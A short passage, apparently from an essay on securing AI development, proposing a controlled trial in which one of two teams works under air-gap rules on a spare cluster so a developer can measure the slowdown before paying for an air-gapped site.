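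A developer could measure the slowdown before committing to a building. It could give two similar teams the same medium-sized RL project, have one of them work under air-gap rules on a spare cluster, and compare how long they took and how good their models were. Even a $20 million trial would be cheap compared with a site that costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
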